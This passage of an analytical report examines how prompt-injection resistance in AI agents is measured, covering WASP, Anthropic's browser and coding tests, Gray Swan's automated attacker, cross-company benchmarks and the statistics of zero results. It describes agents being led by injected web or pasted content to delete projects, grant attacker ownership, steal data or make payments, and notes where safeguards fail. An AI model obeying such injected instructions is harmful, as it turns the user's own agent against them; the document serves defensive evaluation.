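Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of altered images didn't protect models either. Generating new attacks against the model throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used. Self-play systems such as ARLAS follow this approach, but none was among the 12 defences. The closest was DataSentinel, which failed every time even though its makers had trained it to withstand adaptive attacks.

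### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

WASP counts starting the attacker's task separately from completing it. For example, an agent in the kettle shop might open the account settings as the attacker instructed but never find the form for changing the address.

Evtimov and colleagues wrote 21 goals for the attacker, such as deleting the user's project on GitLab or making the attacker one of its owners. They combined each goal with two easy user tasks and two versions of the injection, for 84 cases per model. The counts below follow from their percentages:

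| Model | Started the attacker's task | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 72 of 84 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 43 of 84 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 of 84 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28 of 84 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 19 of 84 | 1 |

The models completed at most a fifth of the attacks they started. The researchers attribute the low rate to the models' lack of skill and warn that more capable agents could be more dangerous unless their resistance improves. The tests date from early 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks.

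If a program checks only whether the attacker's goal was met, it counts an agent that obeyed the injection and then got stuck as having resisted it. A later model might obey fewer injections but complete more of those it obeys, so the attack success rate could rise even though training had helped.

### Anthropic's browser agents, with and without other safeguards

In November 2025, Anthropic said that it trains Claude on prompt injections embedded in simulated web content. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for identifying malicious instructions and refusing to follow them. Anthropic also scans untrusted content with classifiers, which work like the guard models described earlier.

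The company tested its Chrome extension with an attacker that tries and combines known techniques, with 100 attempts in each environment. The table shows the share of injections that succeeded among those the model encountered:

| Model | No other safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
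| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The first column comes closest to showing the effect of training alone. Opus 4.5's attack success rate was 5.8 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's, though the two models differ in more than their training on injections. The improved safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's rate by another 6.6 points. They also brought all four models within one point of each other, so a user of the finished product would have gained little by choosing the more resistant model. Anthropic still called a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk.

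Anthropic has since published two more sets of browser results in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Anthropic used 129 environments for the Opus 5 card in July 2026, and Anthropic used 110 for the Fable 5.1 card that September. The models had seen none of these environments in training. The attacker had ten attempts in each, and the company chose environments in which the agent would always encounter the injection. All the results below are for models that reason before acting, without the safeguards against injections:

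| Model | July: attempts that succeeded | July: environments breached | September: attempts that succeeded | September: environments breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fable 5 | Not reported | Not reported | 6.04% | 18 of 110 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |
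| Fable 5.1 | Not reported | Not reported | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 |

The drop from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5 is the best sign that a developer can build resistance into a commercial browser agent, since neither model had help from classifiers. The drop doesn't show how much the simulated pages helped, because the two models also differ in other ways. Greater general ability doesn't explain the improvement well, because Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5 even though Anthropic designed the Mythos models for its hardest technical problems.

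The company then repeated the tests with auto mode, which adds probes that flag likely injections in what the agent is about to read, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.8 in July and one against Fable 5 in September. None succeeded against the other models in the table. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude Cowork, the product it used for these tests, without the probes, so the higher rates in the table come from a configuration that no customer uses.

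#### A safeguard that made the agent weaker

Fable 5.1's 2.64% figure includes attempts handled by an older model, which takes over when classifiers detect a possible cybersecurity or biology risk. The older model took over in 16% of the September browser attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

Of the 1,100 attempts (ten in each of 110 environments), about 176 went to an older model and about 924 stayed with Fable 5.1. That puts the attack success rate at about 12% for the older models and 0.9% for Fable 5.1. The two groups may have faced different injections, since text that sets off a cybersecurity classifier is probably not typical, but nearly all the successful attacks on older models were against Opus 4.8, the weakest model in the July test. A classifier meant to stop users from misusing the model can therefore expose them to other people's injections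 by switching them to an older model.

### A stronger attacker against the same models

Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade attacks coding agents, not browser agents, but the results show how much a score depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the first version on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The company later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks.

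| Model, with reasoning | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 did much better than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but much worse against the stronger one. A customer who relied on the first results would have chosen Opus 5, the more vulnerable model against the stronger attacker.

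Anthropic regards the test as very permissive. Real attackers don't usually get to practise on the exact task they will attack, and making 200 attempts could get them noticed, so 90.93% shouldn't be read as the risk to an ordinary user. But this doesn't make the 2.68% figure more credible, because the first attacker had also practised on these scenarios and had just as many attempts.

The probes helped some models much more than others. They lowered the stronger attacker's success by almost 73 points against Opus 5 but by fewer than four against Sonnet 5. Adding the probes' average benefit to a model's own score would therefore give a poor estimate of how well the model and probes work together.

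Anthropic's red-teamers developed the September browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and the company reused them on newer models instead of running the stronger attacker. Attackers therefore could not adapt their attacks to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, the browser test is closer to one with fixed injections.

#### Does reasoning before acting help?

Changes in the tests make it hard to judge from Anthropic's earlier figures how well agents trained this way resist attacks. In July, Opus 5 seemed to resist injections on a desktop about equally well with and without reasoning. Gray Swan later discovered that the runs labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning. In the corrected test, attacks succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without.

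Reasoning doesn't consistently help agents resist attacks. Against the stronger coding attacker, it cut the attack success rate for Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47% but raised it for Opus 5 from 84.94% to 90.93%. A developer who trains agents on injected pages should therefore test them with the reasoning setting customers will use.

### How do different companies' models compare?

Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections is the closest thing to an independent comparison. It uses attacks that people wrote during public competitions and that also worked on models other than their original targets. The scenarios cover coding, software tools and computer use, and the attackers' goals include stealing private data and making unwanted payments. Gray Swan developed the benchmark with model developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States, so it is not fully independent of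 the companies whose models it tests. The figures below come from Anthropic's reports.

| Version | Model | One attempt | Up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| July | Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| July | Muse Spark | Not reported | 16.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| September: 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
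| September | Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| September | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not reported | 9.2% |

In the September version, most of the other companies' models failed between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts. The differences between companies are large, and the method doesn't obviously favour Anthropic, whose models ran without injection-specific safeguards. Its competitors' models ran in their publicly available form and may have had such safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked directly, since attacks tailored to those models would make them look worse.

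The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts more than doubled between the July and September versions of the benchmark. The September version had more scenarios and attacks and also included the fallback to older models, so comparing a model's scores on the two versions can't show whether it improved.

Fable 5.1's remaining failures were mostly in computer use, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0% with software tools. The computer-use result is relevant to browser agents that work from screenshots. A single average could hide which tasks the agent most needs training on.

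OpenAI's own tests rank the three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's July test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's success rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In Gray Swan's test, Luna was the weakest, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts, and Sol was the strongest. The choice of attacks can evidently reverse a ranking within one model family.

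Newer models have come out since these tests, including Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

#### How much do repeated attempts matter?

VentureBeat reports results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%.

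If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The lower figure suggests that attacks failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Anthropic's later cards use 14 scenarios for this kind of test, and 78.6% and 57.1% correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14.

### What does a zero mean?

The Decoder suggested in its headline on the July browser result that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments, which is impressive but can't establish that the true success rate is zero.

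If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no successes in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. This is the same 3/n limit that applied to false alarms, and its exact form is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For Anthropic's tests, the limit depends on what counts as an independent trial:

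| Test with auto mode | If each environment is one trial | If each attempt is one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in July | 2.3% (129 trials) | 0.23% (1,290 trials) |
| Fable 5.1 in September | 2.7% (110 trials) | 0.27% (1,100 trials) |

Ten attempts in the same environment are not independent. Without safeguards, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in July. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about 40 environments, but they occurred in only 11. When one attack succeeds in an environment, several usually do, so the 2.3% limit is safer to use than the 0.23% limit.

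Even a 1% rate matters because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If agents read every copy and obey 1% of them, about ten people are affected. The 1% figure is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower, but testers would need many more environments to find out.

The calculation covers only attacks like those in the test. Repeating those attacks, however many times, cannot predict how often a stronger attacker will succeed. VentureBeat reported that in February, Opus 4.6 had a 0% attack success rate over 200 attempts in a coding environment. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its coding attempts against Opus 5, a later model.

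A result of zero can also mislead when it covers only part of a test. The stronger version of Shade had no successful attacks in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which by the same formula suggests an attack success rate below about 0.1%. But a classifier had already sent about 64% of requests to an older model, so the remaining requests may have contained easier injections. The 2,826 requests also came from only 40 scenarios.

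OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### What does resistance cost the user?

Anthropic's browser results show how often attacks succeeded, but not how many of the users' tasks the agents finished. If an agent with auto mode blocked every attack in the 110 environments but also blocked some of the clicks its user wanted, it would have the same attack success rate as an agent that blocked every attack and finished every task.

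Anthropic measures whether its models refuse reasonable requests. Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, helped with 98.4% of legitimate security-related coding requests, and Opus 5 helped with 99.7%. These tests show that the models haven't become generally unhelpful, but not whether an agent will follow a shop's own instruction to enter an order number, because the requests come from the user and not from a page.

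Anthropic does report one drawback, the fallback to older models, which affected 23% of Fable 5.1's runs and 60% of Fable 5's in Gray Swan's September benchmark. In those runs, a user would have received answers from a less capable model than the one they chose. The benchmark consists of attacks, though, so the share in ordinary browsing is probably much lower.

The research systems described earlier give clearer measurements. Meta-SecAlign's training and WARD's false alarms each reduced task completion only slightly, and DMAST's agent completed more tasks after training than before. Training for resistance therefore doesn't have to make an agent less useful, but these results come from small models on benchmarks, and only the WARD result comes close to measuring how much a safeguard like auto mode hinders an agent.

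Nasr and colleagues explain why detectors can raise more false alarms when attackers adapt. Many of the successful injections in their tests looked like ordinary workplace notes, with no obvious harm or attempt to replace the user's request. Catching them would require a stricter detector that also flags more harmless text, as would catching the fake listings that WARD missed. Tests with crude injections could therefore underestimate a detector's false-alarm rate, since its makers might later have to make it stricter.

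### Attacks that the tests leave out

The chance that an attack will succeed against a real user depends on these rates and also on how often people encounter injections, what their agents can access, and whether an attacker has studied the product. Tests outside the developers' own suites, such as LayerX's puzzle game and Zscaler's payment test, have found other kinds of weaknesses.

An agent can become more resistant to injections in web pages while becoming less resistant to those elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test the company reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak spot as text that users paste in themselves.

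If a customer copies the kettle's reviews into a chat and asks for a summary, the same hostile review arrives inside the customer's own message. A model trained to ignore instructions in web pages may treat the review as part of the request. Opus 5.5's results don't show that training on web pages caused this weakness. A developer could test this by training one model on injections that arrive only through pages and another on injections from both pages and pasted text, then giving both models the same reviews in each form.
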